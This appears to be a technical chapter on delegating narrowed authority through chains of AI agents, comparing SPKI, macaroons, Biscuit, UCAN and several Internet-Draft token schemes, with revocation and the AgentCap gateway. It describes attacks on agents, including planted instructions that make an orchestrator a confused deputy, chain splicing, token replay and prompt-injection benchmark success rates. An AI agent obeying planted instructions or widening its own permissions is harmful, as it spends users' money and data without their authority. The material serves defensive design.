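Version 1.0 followed in November. Every Shopify store publishes a Poppy file automatically, and Muse looks for one on each site it visits, according to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026). But when PyTorchKR checked the files of three Shopify stores on November 17, they still used version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent that supported only 1.0 could not use them. Signed approvals, and payments tied to a particular approval, were still on the roadmap.

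## Narrowing by the holder of a token

If the orchestrator makes the reader's token itself, no server has a record of the narrower limits, so the token must prevent the reader from removing them. Several token formats do this with cryptography.

### Calculating the overlap of SPKI certificates

In SPKI, a certificate framework from the 1990s, each participant has a private key for signing and a public key that others use to check the signatures. Ana can delegate by signing a certificate that names the orchestrator's public key. The orchestrator can then sign a certificate for the payer without contacting Ana.

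Ellison et al. reduce each certificate to five fields: the issuer's key (I), the key of the subject, who receives the permission (S), a yes-or-no flag for further delegation (D), the authorization (A) and the validity period (V). Two certificates in a row combine into one:

(I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁) + (I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂) → (I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂)

This works only if the subject of the first certificate issued the second (S₁ = I₂), the first allows delegation, and neither overlap is empty. Suppose a compromised orchestrator tries to give the payer more than Ana allowed:

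| Field | Ana's certificate | Orchestrator's certificate | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Ana | Orchestrator | Ana |
| Subject | Orchestrator | Payer | Payer |
| May delegate | Yes | No | No |
| Payments | At most 500 euros | At most 1,000 euros | At most 500 euros |
| Valid | 10:00 to 11:00 | 10:10 to 11:30 | 10:10 to 11:00 |

The excess has no effect, so the payment service never needs to check whether the second certificate lies within the first. For a longer chain, it repeats the calculation with each further certificate. Whoever does the calculation can also sign the result as a new certificate, so that later verifiers don't have to repeat the calculation.

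The service needs rules for finding the overlap of two permission descriptions. SPKI writes permissions as nested lists, such as `(pay (* range numeric le "500"))`, and matches them element by element. The same rules work for every application, but only if everyone puts the elements in the same order. Matching can also be slow. Bandmann and Dam found that when both permissions contain long lists of alternatives, a straightforward program needs time and memory that grow with the square of the permissions' size. With the restricted syntax they propose, the time grows almost linearly.

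The delegation flag lets Ana forbid the orchestrator to delegate, but if she allows it, she can't stop the orchestrator from giving the payer the right to delegate too.

### How macaroons chain their conditions

A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add conditions. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced the format for cloud services, where certificate systems such as SPKI had seen little use. They acknowledge that the only real advantages of macaroons over such systems are speed and ease of adoption.

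Macaroons use HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short tag. Anyone with the key can recalculate the tag, but nobody can work out the key from the tag or produce a valid tag without the key.

Suppose the file store issues a macaroon for the reading half of Ana's grant. It chooses an identifier, n, and a secret root key, K, and records that n stands for reading under /finance/2026/ until 11:00. The orchestrator then adds two conditions for the reader, which Birgisson and colleagues call caveats:

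- c₁: the folder is /finance/2026/q3/
- c₂: the time is before 10:30

The file store calculates the first tag and the orchestrator calculates the other two:

t₀ = HMAC(K, n)

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁)

t₂ = HMAC(t₁, c₂)

Each tag is the key for the next. The orchestrator receives n and t₀ from the file store and gives the reader n, c₁, c₂ and t₂, but not the earlier tags. When the reader requests a file, the file store looks up K, recalculates all three tags and compares the last with the one in the macaroon. If they match, it checks the request against the recorded grant and both conditions.

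The reader can see the conditions but can't remove one:

| Change the reader might try | Tag it would need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the time limit, c₂ | t₁ | Fails, because the reader can't work out t₁ from t₂ |
| Remove the folder limit, c₁ | HMAC(t₀, c₂) | Fails, because the reader doesn't have t₀ |
| Change 10:30 to 10:50 | HMAC(t₁, new condition) | Fails, because the reader doesn't have t₁ |
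| Add a condition, c₃ | HMAC(t₂, c₃) | Works, because the reader has t₂ |

This protection works only if the orchestrator adds both limits before it first sends the macaroon to the reader. If it sends a macaroon with only the folder limit and later sends one with both limits, the reader can keep using the first, because adding a condition to one copy does not narrow the copies that other agents already hold.

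Only the file store can verify this macaroon, because verification requires the root key, and anyone with that key can create macaroons with any conditions. Ana's grant therefore needs a second macaroon from the payment service. If the two services shared a root key, a dishonest operator of the file store could create payment tokens.

A copied macaroon normally works for whoever has it, but conditions can reduce the danger. An agent might add an expiry time of a few seconds just before sending its macaroon, so that a copy in a log file soon stops working. A condition can also provide holder binding by requiring a signature from a particular private key.

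### Why added conditions need no comparison

Let R be the set of requests that the original macaroon allows, and let Cᵢ be the set of requests that meet condition cᵢ. A macaroon with k conditions allows only requests that belong to all of these sets:

[parent] = R ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ

Adding one more condition gives

[child] = R ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ ∩ Cₖ₊₁ = [parent] ∩ Cₖ₊₁

Whatever condition the holder adds, the child token permits only requests that the parent also permits, because a request must meet all the parent's conditions as well as the new one. Nobody has to compare the two tokens to check this.

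If Ana's limit is 500 euros and the orchestrator adds "at most 1,000 euros", the new condition changes nothing. If a macaroon limits the folder to q2 and someone adds a limit to q3, the macaroon no longer allows any requests. This is safe, but the reader may find out only when the file store refuses its first request.

The orchestrator can add any limit that the service understands, in any form, whereas Niyikiza's comparison refuses some valid children.

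The argument has three premises, and a careless implementation can violate any of them.

Conditions can only restrict what a token permits. Madden (2024) describes macaroons that carry standard OAuth fields, including the expiry time, as conditions. The server must apply the earliest expiry in the token, because if it used only the last one, a holder could extend its own access by adding a later time. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that a list of conditions could start with "or", so that a user can choose between two sign-in services. If a later holder could add an entry to that list, it could widen the permission, so the alternatives have to go inside a single condition that nobody can extend.

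**The verifier refuses a request if it doesn't recognize every condition in the token.** A file store that skipped an unrecognized condition would give the reader everything the parent allows. In the macaroon paper's procedure, the service lists the conditions that are true of the request and requires every condition in the macaroon to be on that list. An unknown condition is never on the list, so the request fails.

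**The verifier must test each condition against the action that the service will actually perform.** A 200-euro limit can be exceeded if the service checks the amount before converting it to euros. A condition that the purpose is "audit" gives little protection if the agent states its own purpose. Prohibitions need particular care, because "the operation is not `delete`" does not block deletion in a service that calls it `remove`.

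Even when all three hold, the parent may later allow more than Ana intended, as can happen when the meaning of a scope string changes. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. Macaroons issued before the change may not rule out deletion. They suggest refusing the new operation to old macaroons, or including the service's version as a condition in each macaroon.

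### Conditions that another service confirms

Some limits depend on facts that the payment service doesn't have. The orchestrator might want the company's approval service to confirm each invoice before the payer can pay it. Macaroons handle this with what Birgisson and colleagues call a third-party caveat:

1. The orchestrator chooses a new random key, r. It encrypts r and the requirement "invoice approved" so that only the approval service can read them.
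2. It encrypts r again, using the macaroon's current tag as the key, so that the payment service can recover it later.
3. It adds both encrypted messages to the macaroon as one condition and calculates the next tag.
4. The payer sends the first message to the approval service, which checks the invoice and returns a second macaroon with r as its root key. This confirmation may be valid for only a minute.
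5. The payer sends both macaroons to the payment service, which recalculates the tags, recovers r and verifies the confirmation.

The payment service needs no previous relationship with the approval service. The same method can revoke access if the condition requires a fresh confirmation that Ana's grant still stands. Before sending the confirmation, the payer should tie it to the main macaroon by hashing their tags together. Otherwise, a dishonest service that received the confirmation might use it with a different macaroon.

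Birgisson and colleagues ran timing tests on a 2.33 GHz server. An HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, and an RSA signature took 458 microseconds. A Node.js implementation of macaroons took 56 microseconds to add a condition and 69 microseconds to verify a macaroon. In a test image-sharing application, checking a macaroon with four conditions added 0.47 milliseconds to each request on average. Confirmation by a separate sign-in service, which ran inside the user's browser, added about 3 milliseconds.

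The same tests suggested that a public-key version would be too slow, because each delegation needs a new key pair and creating one with RSA took 54 milliseconds. Newer signature methods such as Ed25519 create keys far faster, which mostly removes that objection.

### Biscuit

Biscuit is a public-key token based on the macaroon design. It consists of blocks. Each signature covers one block's content and the public key for the next block, according to *Crate biscuit_auth*, the Docs.rs documentation for Biscuit's reference library. The token also carries the private key that matches the last of these public keys.

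To narrow a token, the orchestrator creates a new key pair and writes a block with its conditions. It signs the block and the new public key with the private key from the token, then replaces that private key with the new one. The payer never sees the old private key, so it can't remove the orchestrator's block and present the rest as a complete token. A holder can also seal a Biscuit to prevent further changes, as Hackage's *biscuit-haskell-0.2.1.0* explains.

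Any service with the root public key can verify the token but can't use that key to create one. Ana's file store and payment service could therefore accept the same Biscuit from the company's authorization server, and neither could forge one that the other would accept.

Macaroons leave the wording of conditions to each service. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) describes this as a challenge for developers, who must design their own way to encode and test them. Biscuit instead uses a version of Datalog, a logic language built from facts and rules. Ana's grant and the payer's limit might look like this:

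```
// Block 0, signed with the root key
read_folder("/finance/2026/");
pay_limit(500);
check if time($t), $t < 2026-12-07T11:00:00Z;

// Block 1, added by the orchestrator for the payer
check if operation("pay"), amount($a), $a <= 200;
```

The first two lines of block 0 are facts that describe Ana's grant. A check must find matching facts or the request fails. When the payer tries to pay an invoice, the payment service adds facts about the request, such as `operation("pay")` and `amount(350)`, and applies its own policy:

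```
allow if operation("pay"), amount($a), pay_limit($max), $a <= $max;
```

The policy alone would allow 350 euros, but the check in block 1 fails, so the service refuses.

Facts create a risk that plain conditions don't. The payer could add a block that contains `pay_limit(5000)`, or one with `amount(1)` to satisfy the orchestrator's check. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit tutorial* describes an early version of the format that prohibited later blocks from adding facts about the token's basic rights. Current versions track where each fact came from. By default, the service's policy uses only facts from block 0 and from the service itself, and a check can also use facts from its own block. The payer's false facts therefore affect only checks that the payer wrote.

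A policy can make an exception by accepting facts from other blocks, such as those signed by a named outside party. Such a block can add rights, so the argument that additions only restrict no longer applies to it. Whoever writes the policy has to treat that signer as a source of authority.

Two parties can share a language and still use different names for the same value. If the payment service calls the amount `sum`, the orchestrator's check for `amount` finds nothing and the service refuses every payment, which is inconvenient but safe.

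Hackage's *Auth Biscuit* describes Biscuit as a bearer token, which means anyone with a copy can use it. If the orchestrator sends Ana's combined token to a dishonest file store, the store could use it to make payments. The orchestrator should therefore add a check that limits the token to reading before it contacts the file store.

### UCAN

UCAN tokens name both the agent that delegates and the agent that receives the permission by their public keys. A simplified token from the orchestrator to the payer might contain:

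```json
{
  "iss": "did:key:orchestrator",
  "aud": "did:key:payer",
  "sub": "did:key:company-account",
  "cmd": "/invoice/pay",
  "pol": [["<=", ".amount", 200]],
  "exp": 1796639400
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the account that the permission concerns, `cmd` names the permitted command, and `pol` lists conditions on its arguments. The number in `exp` stands for 10:30 on December 7. (Real tokens have long strings of characters in place of the agents' names.)

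To pay an invoice, the payer signs a separate message, called an invocation, that contains the command, its arguments and references to the tokens that prove the payer's authority. Suppose authority was delegated from the account's key to Ana, then to the orchestrator, and then to the payer. The payment service checks that the chain starts with the account's key, that each later token's issuer is the recipient of the token before it, and that the payer signed the invocation.

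Commands form a hierarchy, so `/invoice` covers `/invoice/pay`, and the service compares them one path segment at a time. It tests the payer's arguments against every policy in the chain but doesn't compare the policies with each other. For example, a payment of 350 euros satisfies Ana's limit but fails the orchestrator's.

A thief who copies the tokens can't use them without the payer's private key. But every agent then needs a key pair and a safe place to keep it, even a helper that runs for only a few seconds.

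### OAuth tokens that a client signs

An ordinary OAuth client can't make a child token, because only the authorization server can sign one. The July 2026 Internet-Draft *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues) proposes a scheme that would let the client sign one itself. The authorization server issues a root token tied to the orchestrator's public key. The orchestrator signs a child token with the matching private key and ties it to the reader's public key.

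The reader sends the file store the whole chain and a fresh signature made with its own private key. The signature covers the web address of the request and a hash of the chain, so a copied chain is useless without the reader's key.

Unlike macaroons, these tokens do need a subset check. Each child states its own permissions, and the file store must compare them with the parent's:

| Part of the token | Rule for the child |
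|---|---|
| Scope | Every string must also be in the parent's scope |
| Authorization details | The parent must cover them under rules for that type |
| Services that may accept the token | Each must be in the parent's list |
| Expiry | No later than the parent's |
| Number of further delegations | At least one fewer than the parent allows |

If the child leaves out the list of services or the expiry time, the parent's limit still applies. If the child leaves out the scope or the authorization details, it loses those permissions. Leaving out a field therefore never gives the child broader permissions than the parent, which avoids the problem of missing limits.

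The scope rule is sound if each string always adds permissions, but it is too simple for part of Ana's case. If the orchestrator holds `files.read.finance.y2026.*`, it can't give the reader `files.read.finance.y2026.q3.*`, because the second string isn't in the orchestrator's list. Asor's wildcard rule would accept the narrower scope.

The 500-euro limit raises a different problem because the orchestrator may pass on authorization details only if a specification defines how to compare objects of that type. Without such rules, the file store or payment service must reject even an exact copy of the parent's object. Niyikiza's token type comes with comparison rules, so combining the two drafts could solve this problem.

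Li and colleagues also address tokens that combine a scope with authorization details. A child token might keep the scope `payments:create` but drop the details that limit payments to 500 euros. The draft requires a service to reject the chain if dropping or narrowing either part could increase what the token allows.

Only the key that signed a child token links it to its parent. If the orchestrator used one key for grants from both Ana and Ben, the payer could take a child token meant for Ben's account and attach it to Ana's root token. The chain would pass if Ana's token covered the child's permissions. The draft recommends a separate key for each token, which prevents this.

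Li and colleagues also require broader consent from the owner than ordinary OAuth does. Ana must approve both the orchestrator's ability to delegate and the maximum number of steps, and approving an ordinary access token does not count as approving either. The draft doesn't specify how to explain this to her, and a screen asking for a "delegation depth of 2" would mean little to most people.

The draft has become stricter since its March version, which only recommended tying a child token to its recipient's key and allowed chains of unlimited length. That version also describes how local delegation protects privacy by hiding from the authorization server which helpers an agent uses and when they work. But an employer that wants this information for an audit must rely on the agents' own logs.

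### Which format suits an agent

The formats differ most in who can verify a token and what a thief can do with a copy:

| Format | Who can verify it | Does a copy work? | How it expresses limits | What the verifier compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPKI | Anyone who trusts the first key in the chain | No | Nested lists | Nothing, but it calculates overlaps |
| Macaroons | The service that issued it | Yes, unless a condition prevents it | Each service decides | Nothing |
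| Biscuit | Anyone with the root public key | Yes, unless a check prevents it | Datalog | Nothing |
| UCAN | Anyone, from the public keys in the chain | No | Commands and conditions on arguments | Commands |
| OAuth draft | Any resource server that trusts the authorization server | No | Scopes and authorization details | Every permission at every step |

For the payer, holder binding is probably worth the trouble of managing keys, because a copied token could cost the company money. For a reader that opens a single folder, a macaroon that expires in a few minutes would be enough if the file store supports the format. Such a store may be hard to find because macaroons have no formal standard, which Madden lists as a reason not to use them. Biscuit has a published specification and libraries in several programming languages, and has been a project of the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software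 organization, since 2025.

Whatever the format, the software that runs the agent should keep tokens and private keys, like passwords, out of the language model's input.

Researchers have started to build these tokens into systems for agents, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes two. The Agent Identity Protocol uses signed credentials that tie delegated authority to specific invocations. In Ana's case, such a credential could authorize payment of one invoice and no other. CAPMAS selects a scope based on the meaning of the task and puts it in a macaroon, which each agent can narrow before passing it on.

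Zhou and Zhang point out that the choice of scope in CAPMAS may depend on a model, while the cryptography prevents later agents from expanding that scope. If the model gives the reader agent access to all of /finance/ when that agent needs only the third quarter, the macaroon will enforce the overly broad limit.

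## Checking a chain of delegations

When the reader requests a file, the file store receives a chain of tokens and must decide whether to return the file, ideally without contacting another server. Niyikiza's Attenuating Authorization Tokens draft, which supplied the constraint types for Ana's grant, describes this decision step by step. It defines six invariants, which are rules that every valid chain must satisfy.

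### Ana's chain

Suppose the company's authorization server issues a root token to the orchestrator at 10:00. Ten minutes later, the orchestrator signs a child token for the reader.

| Field | Root token | Child token |
|---|---|---|
| `iss`: who signed it | Authorization server | Orchestrator, identified by a hash of its public key |
| `cnf`: the holder's public key | Orchestrator's key | Reader's key |
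| `iat`: time of issue | 10:00 | 10:10 |
| `exp`: expiry | 11:00 | 10:30 |
| `del_depth`: delegations so far | 0 | 1 |
| `del_max_depth`: most delegations allowed | 2 | 1 |
| `par_hash`: hash of the parent | None | Hash of the root token |
| Tools | `read_file` under /finance/2026, `pay_invoice` up to 500 euros | `read_file` under /finance/2026/q3 |

At 10:15, the reader requests a report. It sends both tokens and a short proof, which it signs with its own private key:

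```json
{
  "jti": "proof-81c4",
  "iat": 1796638500,
  "aat_id": "reader-token-1",
  "aat_tool": "read_file",
  "aat_aud": "https://files.example.com",
  "hta": {"path": "/finance/2026/q3/report.pdf"}
}
```

The proof has its own identifier (`jti`) and names the child token, the tool, the service and the arguments. The file store then checks the six invariants:

| Invariant | Formula | Values in Ana's chain |
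|---|---|---|
| Who may delegate | child.iss = hash(parent.cnf) | Both are the hash of the orchestrator's key |
| Depth | child.del_depth = parent.del_depth + 1 | 1 = 0 + 1 |
| | child.del_depth ≤ parent.del_max_depth | 1 ≤ 2 |
| | child.del_depth ≤ child.del_max_depth | 1 ≤ 1 |
| | child.del_depth ≤ the file store's own limit | 1 ≤ 5 |
| | child.del_max_depth ≤ parent.del_max_depth | 1 ≤ 2 |
| Lifetime | child.exp ≤ parent.exp | 10:30 ≤ 11:00 |
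| | child.exp > now | 10:30 > 10:15 |
| | child.exp > child.iat | 10:30 > 10:10 |
| | child.iat ≥ parent.iat | 10:10 ≥ 10:00 |
| | child.iat ≤ now + 30 seconds | 10:10 ≤ 10:15:30 |
| | child.exp ≤ child.iat + 90 days | 20 minutes ≤ 90 days |
| Capability | tools(child) ⊆ tools(parent) | {`read_file`} ⊆ {`read_file`, `pay_invoice`} |
| | Each parent constraint covers the child's | /finance/2026 contains /finance/2026/q3 |
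| Link to the parent | child.par_hash = SHA-256(parent) | Both are the hash of the root token |
| Proof of possession | The proof's signature verifies under leaf.cnf | The reader's key signed the proof |

(The 30 seconds and 90 days are the draft's recommended values, and the file store's limit of five is an example.)

Every rule holds and the report is in the permitted folder, so the file store returns it. The store has verified three signatures, one on each token and one on the proof, and needed only the authorization server's public key in advance.

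The tokens don't identify Ana. Niyikiza leaves out the usual field for the user because an agent that signs a child token could put any name there. If the file store needs to log whose authority the reader used, the company must add its own field and define how it passes down the chain.

### What each invariant prevents

The file store checks the request against only the leaf token, so Ana's limits apply only if the invariants hold at every step above it.

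The reader has a copy of the root token because it must send the whole chain with every request. Without the rule on who may delegate, the reader could write a new child of the root token with all of Ana's permissions, name itself as the holder and sign the token with its own key. The file store prevents this by verifying each child's signature with the key in its parent. This check identifies only a key, so whoever runs the system must record which agent has which key.

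Without the depth rules, the reader could pass its permission to another agent, and that agent could do the same, however few delegations Ana had allowed. In this chain, any token the reader issued would have a depth of 2, and the file store would refuse it because the reader's token sets a maximum of 1. A depth limit also reduces the number of agents whose judgment about what to delegate matters. Niyikiza warns that a compromised agent can narrow a permission in a way that helps an attacker. For example, a compromised orchestrator could give the payer a token for a single invoice that the attacker has forged, and the token would satisfy all six invariants.

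The lifetime rules stop the orchestrator from signing a token at 10:59 that lets the reader work until midnight. They also reject a child token whose issue time is earlier than its parent's, which would indicate a forged chain or a manipulated clock.

Suppose a compromised orchestrator signs a child token for all of /finance/. The signature, hash, depth and times are correct, because the orchestrator is allowed to sign child tokens. Only the capability rule, which compares constraints as described earlier, detects the problem.

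The link to the parent matters when an agent holds tokens for two tasks under the same key. Suppose Ana has also asked the orchestrator to prepare a tax return. The orchestrator uses the same key for both tasks and holds root token A for the financial review and root token B for the tax return. Both tokens allow it to read /finance/2026/. It derives token C from A for the reader.

Without the parent hash, the reader could present C with B instead of A. The signature on C would verify because both parents name the same key, and C's permissions, depth and lifetime would also be within B's limits. The reader wouldn't gain any extra access, but the file store's log would link the reader's work to the tax return. If Ana canceled the review and revoked A, the reader could continue under B. The parent hash prevents this because C contains A's hash, which differs from B's.

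Asor calls this kind of attack chain splicing and uses the same hash to prevent it. A separate key for each task would also work, as Li and colleagues recommend for their OAuth tokens, but the orchestrator would then have more keys to protect.

Without proof of possession, anyone who found the two tokens in a log file could read the third-quarter folder until 10:30. The proof lists the tool and its arguments, so a thief who also copies the proof can't use it to request a different file.

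The thief could still repeat the same request. The recommended rule accepts a proof dated up to 30 seconds before or after the file store's clock, so a copied proof can work for up to about a minute. Repeating a request to read a report is mostly harmless, but repeating a payment request could pay a supplier twice. For payments, deletions and other irreversible actions, Niyikiza therefore requires the enforcement point to keep a record of the proofs it has already accepted. If the payment service runs on several servers, they need to share this record, so they can't check a payment completely offline, although they can check its chain that way.

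The field that names the service is optional. If two services accept the same chain and offer a tool with the same name, a proof without this field could work at both. Niyikiza recommends requiring the field in that case.

### The order of the checks

The verification algorithm first checks the size of the tokens and rejects any chain that repeats a token identifier. It then verifies, in order, the root token, each parent and child pair, the request and the proof. If any check fails, the enforcement point refuses the request.

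The enforcement point must verify each token's signature before it processes the contents. Otherwise an attacker with no valid token could send malformed data to crash the software that reads it. The only exception is the token identifier, which the algorithm needs to check for duplicates.

A token specifies its own signature algorithm, so an attacker might set it to "none" to try to make the enforcement point skip the signature check. The enforcement point must keep its own list of permitted algorithms and apply it to every token and to the proof, because a strong signature at the end of a chain does not make up for a weak one in the middle.

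### Two other drafts

Asor's Agent Delegation Chain and Hassan's Agent-Delegation header address the same problem. In all three designs, each child's permissions must lie within its parent's, no child may outlive its parent, and a service must check every link. All three also limit the length of a chain. They differ in how they carry and protect it:

| | Niyikiza | Asor | Hassan |
|---|---|---|---|
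| Permissions | Tools with limits on each argument | Scope strings with wildcards, plus constraints | Exact scope strings, plus conditions |
| Link to the parent | Hash of the parent | Hash of the parent | A signature, in a format that each deployment chooses |
| Proof with each request | Covers the tool and its arguments | DPoP, an existing OAuth standard | Signature that must cover the chain |
| How the chain travels | Not defined, but the draft recommends the request body | Not defined | HTTP header |
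| Revocation before expiry | Not defined | Status lists | None |

A DPoP proof covers the method and web address of a request, but Niyikiza points out that a tool call needs more. If a payment amount is in the request body, a compromised gateway could change 150 euros to 200 without invalidating the proof. Niyikiza's proof includes the amount, so the payment service would notice the change.

Asor's eight verification steps require a valid signature on every token and a root signature that verifies under a trusted key, but they do not state which key must have signed a child token. If a programmer accepted any valid signature, the reader could sign itself a new child of the root token. The parent hash would not prevent this, because anyone with a copy of the parent can calculate it. Similarly, Hassan's ten steps do not require the key that signs the request to match a key named in the last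 link, so a thief might be able to sign a request that contains a copied chain. Niyikiza's rules on who may delegate and on proof of possession would close these gaps.

Niyikiza also uses the field `del_max_depth` to limit the number of delegations, while Asor uses it to limit the number of tokens. A root token with a value of 1 can therefore have one child under Niyikiza's rules and none under Asor's. A service that applied Niyikiza's rule to Asor's tokens would allow one delegation too many.

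Some of Hassan's conditions depend on an outside party. For example, a service might accept only customers whose phone subscription is at least two years old. The phone company would sign a yes-or-no answer without revealing the subscription's age. That answer must include a random value the service chose for the current exchange, so the agent needs a fresh answer each time, but the service doesn't have to contact the phone company.

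Hassan also provides sample chains for testing verifiers, including one in which the second link widens the permission and the third narrows it again. A verifier that checks only the last pair will wrongly accept this chain.

All three drafts are individual proposals that no IETF working group had adopted as of their latest known versions. Niyikiza's version 01 expires on December 17, 2026, unless a newer version replaces it. Asor and Hassan both published version 01 of their drafts in September. Each draft's author or the author's company has implemented it. Hassan states that nobody outside has reviewed the header's implementation and that no organization has adopted it.

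The designs are likely to converge somewhat. Asor intends to align the Agent Delegation Chain with Niyikiza's tokens. He also added lower limits to its constraints after Hassan pointed out that these limits were missing.

### Token size and HTTP headers

Each of Niyikiza's tokens is typically 1 to 4 kilobytes. Web servers and the proxies in front of them commonly limit headers to between 4 and 8 kilobytes, so even Ana's chain of two tokens might be too large. The proxy would then return error 431 (headers too large) instead of passing the request to the file store.

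Niyikiza recommends sending the chain in the body of the request. This suits payment requests, which normally have a body. But programs usually fetch files with a GET request, which normally has no body, so a file store might have to offer another way to read files.

Hassan puts the entire chain in a header, ordered from root to leaf. This is convenient for existing services because the rest of the request stays the same. Hassan's links may be smaller, since they need not describe every argument, but a long chain could still exceed a proxy's limit on header size. Hassan forbids personal data in the chain because any proxy that can read the headers can read it. The chain can still reveal which companies' agents work together and what they do.

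In addition to the limit of 64 kilobytes per token, Niyikiza recommends a limit of 256 kilobytes for a whole chain. That leaves room for only four tokens of the maximum size, or 64 tokens of 4 kilobytes each. Services may set other limits, so a chain that the file store accepts could be too large for the payment service. Companies that want to accept each other's chains should compare their limits first.

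### Madden's objection

On June 15, 2026, Niyikiza announced the draft on the OAuth group's mailing list and asked whether the group considered the problem part of its work. The same day, Neil Madden, who favors macaroons, objected that the parent tokens remain valid after an agent derives a child token.

The recipient of a narrowed macaroon gets only the newest tag, while a recipient in Niyikiza's design also gets the parent tokens. Madden asked what would stop an agent at the end of the chain from sending the root token back to the orchestrator.

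In Niyikiza's answer, posted under the name Niki (2026), every token names a key, and a copy is useless without the matching private key. The reader can't use the root token at the file store because it can't sign a proof with the orchestrator's key. Parent tokens deliberately remain valid so that the orchestrator can derive tokens for several helpers and continue its own work. Niyikiza prefers public keys to macaroons because the service that checks a chain often belongs to a different organization from the one that issued the root token, and the two should not have to share a secret.

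This works well against ordinary theft, but Madden's example is harder because the orchestrator has the right key. Suppose a planted instruction leads the reader to send the orchestrator the root token with a request to pay an invoice. If the orchestrator acts under whatever token comes with a request, it will sign the proof itself, and the payment service will accept it. The orchestrator would then be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

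With a macaroon, the only token the reader could send back is its own narrow one. To get similar protection from Niyikiza's tokens, the orchestrator should require the reader to prove that it holds the key in the last token it submits. The reader could do this for its own token but not for the root token.

Niyikiza acknowledges that a thief who steals the orchestrator's private key has all the authority of its token until the token expires or someone revokes it. The design also assumes that agents do not share keys. If a framework gave every agent on a computer the same key, the reader could use the root token directly. The draft recommends separate keys for agents that plan work and agents that call tools.

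Niyikiza promised to explain in the draft that macaroons protect against this kind of backtracking but these tokens do not. Version 01, which has the same date as Madden's message, does not include that explanation. Hassan acknowledges that the header design has the same problem but offers no solution. Asor relies on short lifetimes, holder binding, parent hashes and revocation.

### Revoking a delegation

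Suppose Ana notices something suspicious at 10:20 and withdraws her grant, but the reader's token is valid until 10:30. If the file store checks chains without contacting another system, it can't detect the withdrawal, and the reader can keep using the token for another ten minutes.

Short lifetimes reduce this delay. Asor recommends seconds to minutes for leaf tokens, and Niyikiza recommends limiting them to the expected length of a single tool call. Frequent renewal adds little overhead because the orchestrator can sign new tokens without a server. The orchestrator could give the reader a new one-minute token whenever the reader needs one, and stop if the reader misbehaves.

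But this does not help if the orchestrator itself is compromised, because it would keep signing new tokens until its root token expired at 11:00. The root token has to last for the whole task unless the orchestrator renews it with the authorization server. Niyikiza observes that a 24-hour root token gives its holder a full day of authority, however narrow its permissions are.

Asor's draft adds the status list, a published record of which tokens are still valid. Each token may contain a reference to its entry. The file store downloads the list from time to time and checks every token in the chain against its saved copy. If Ana revokes the root token, the file store rejects any chain that contains it, even if the reader's token has no entry of its own.

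A saved copy can be out of date. If someone revokes a token at time r, the token expires at time e, and the file store downloads a new list every u minutes, the token can keep working for at most

min(e − r, u)

minutes, assuming the publisher updates the list immediately and every download succeeds. In Ana's case, a list that the file store refreshes every five minutes would reduce the delay from ten minutes to five. With one-minute leaf tokens, the list would make little difference to a compromised reader, but it could stop a compromised orchestrator 35 minutes early.

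For payments, even five minutes may be too long. A company can send payment requests through an online delegation server like Sweeney's and keep checking file requests offline. Asor's draft allows this combination but still requires the service to verify the chain.

Niyikiza leaves revoking individual tokens out of the draft and suggests a rule for a later document. Revoking a token would also invalidate its descendants, but not other tokens that the same agents hold. If Ana canceled the financial review, the orchestrator could continue with the tax return. The rule requires the parent hash, because without it the reader could move its token to the tax return.

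VERA, another system for delegated access, revokes connections between agents instead of revoking tokens. Zhou and Zhang write that it represents delegations as a graph and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent path of authorization remains valid. Suppose Ana has delegated to both the orchestrator and an audit agent, and each has delegated to the reader. If she revokes her connection to the orchestrator, the reader can still work for the audit agent.

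This way, canceling one task doesn't interrupt another. But if Ana distrusts the reader itself, she has to revoke every path to it, and she may not know them all. The system also needs a current record of the graph, which a service can't reconstruct from the single chain it receives with a request.

### Chains in AgentCap

*AgentCap* describes a delegation chain in which a central gateway checks permissions on every tool call. A policy engine issues a token for one action on one resource, with an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls. An agent can delegate the token only within the same session, and only if the policy allows delegation between the two types of agent.

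If a and r are the action and resource, b is the budget, e is the expiry and d is the number of further delegations allowed, the child's values must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

These rules are easier to check than Niyikiza's because the action and resource never change, so the gateway doesn't have to compare folders or argument limits. But the orchestrator can't narrow a token for /finance/2026/ to the third quarter. It would have to request a token for the third-quarter folder from the policy engine and then delegate that token to the reader.

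The gateway checks every token in the chain for revocation, so if the orchestrator's token is revoked, the reader's token stops working at the next call.

Revocation can also be automatic. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refused or abnormal call reduces the score by 30%, so three such calls lower it to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274. With the default settings, the agent loses write access after the second call and all access after the third. Normal calls restore the score only slowly. An attacker who can get an agent to make three forbidden calls could therefore stop its work, although stopping the agent is usually better than letting the calls succeed.

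The researchers' tests of the system included 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, two sets of tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads.

| Test and model | Successful attacks without *AgentCap* | With it | User tasks completed under attack without *AgentCap* | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
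| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

*AgentCap* prevented most attacks, but on InjecAgent the agents also completed fewer tasks. With no attack under way, completion fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points across the four settings. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, agents under attack completed 74.88% of tasks with *AgentCap* and 59.64% with Progent, a system in which a model writes the policy for each task. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate arguments that the model had not accounted for.

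Most of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o exploited gaps in what the defense covered. Some aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or data from fields that nobody had marked as untrusted.

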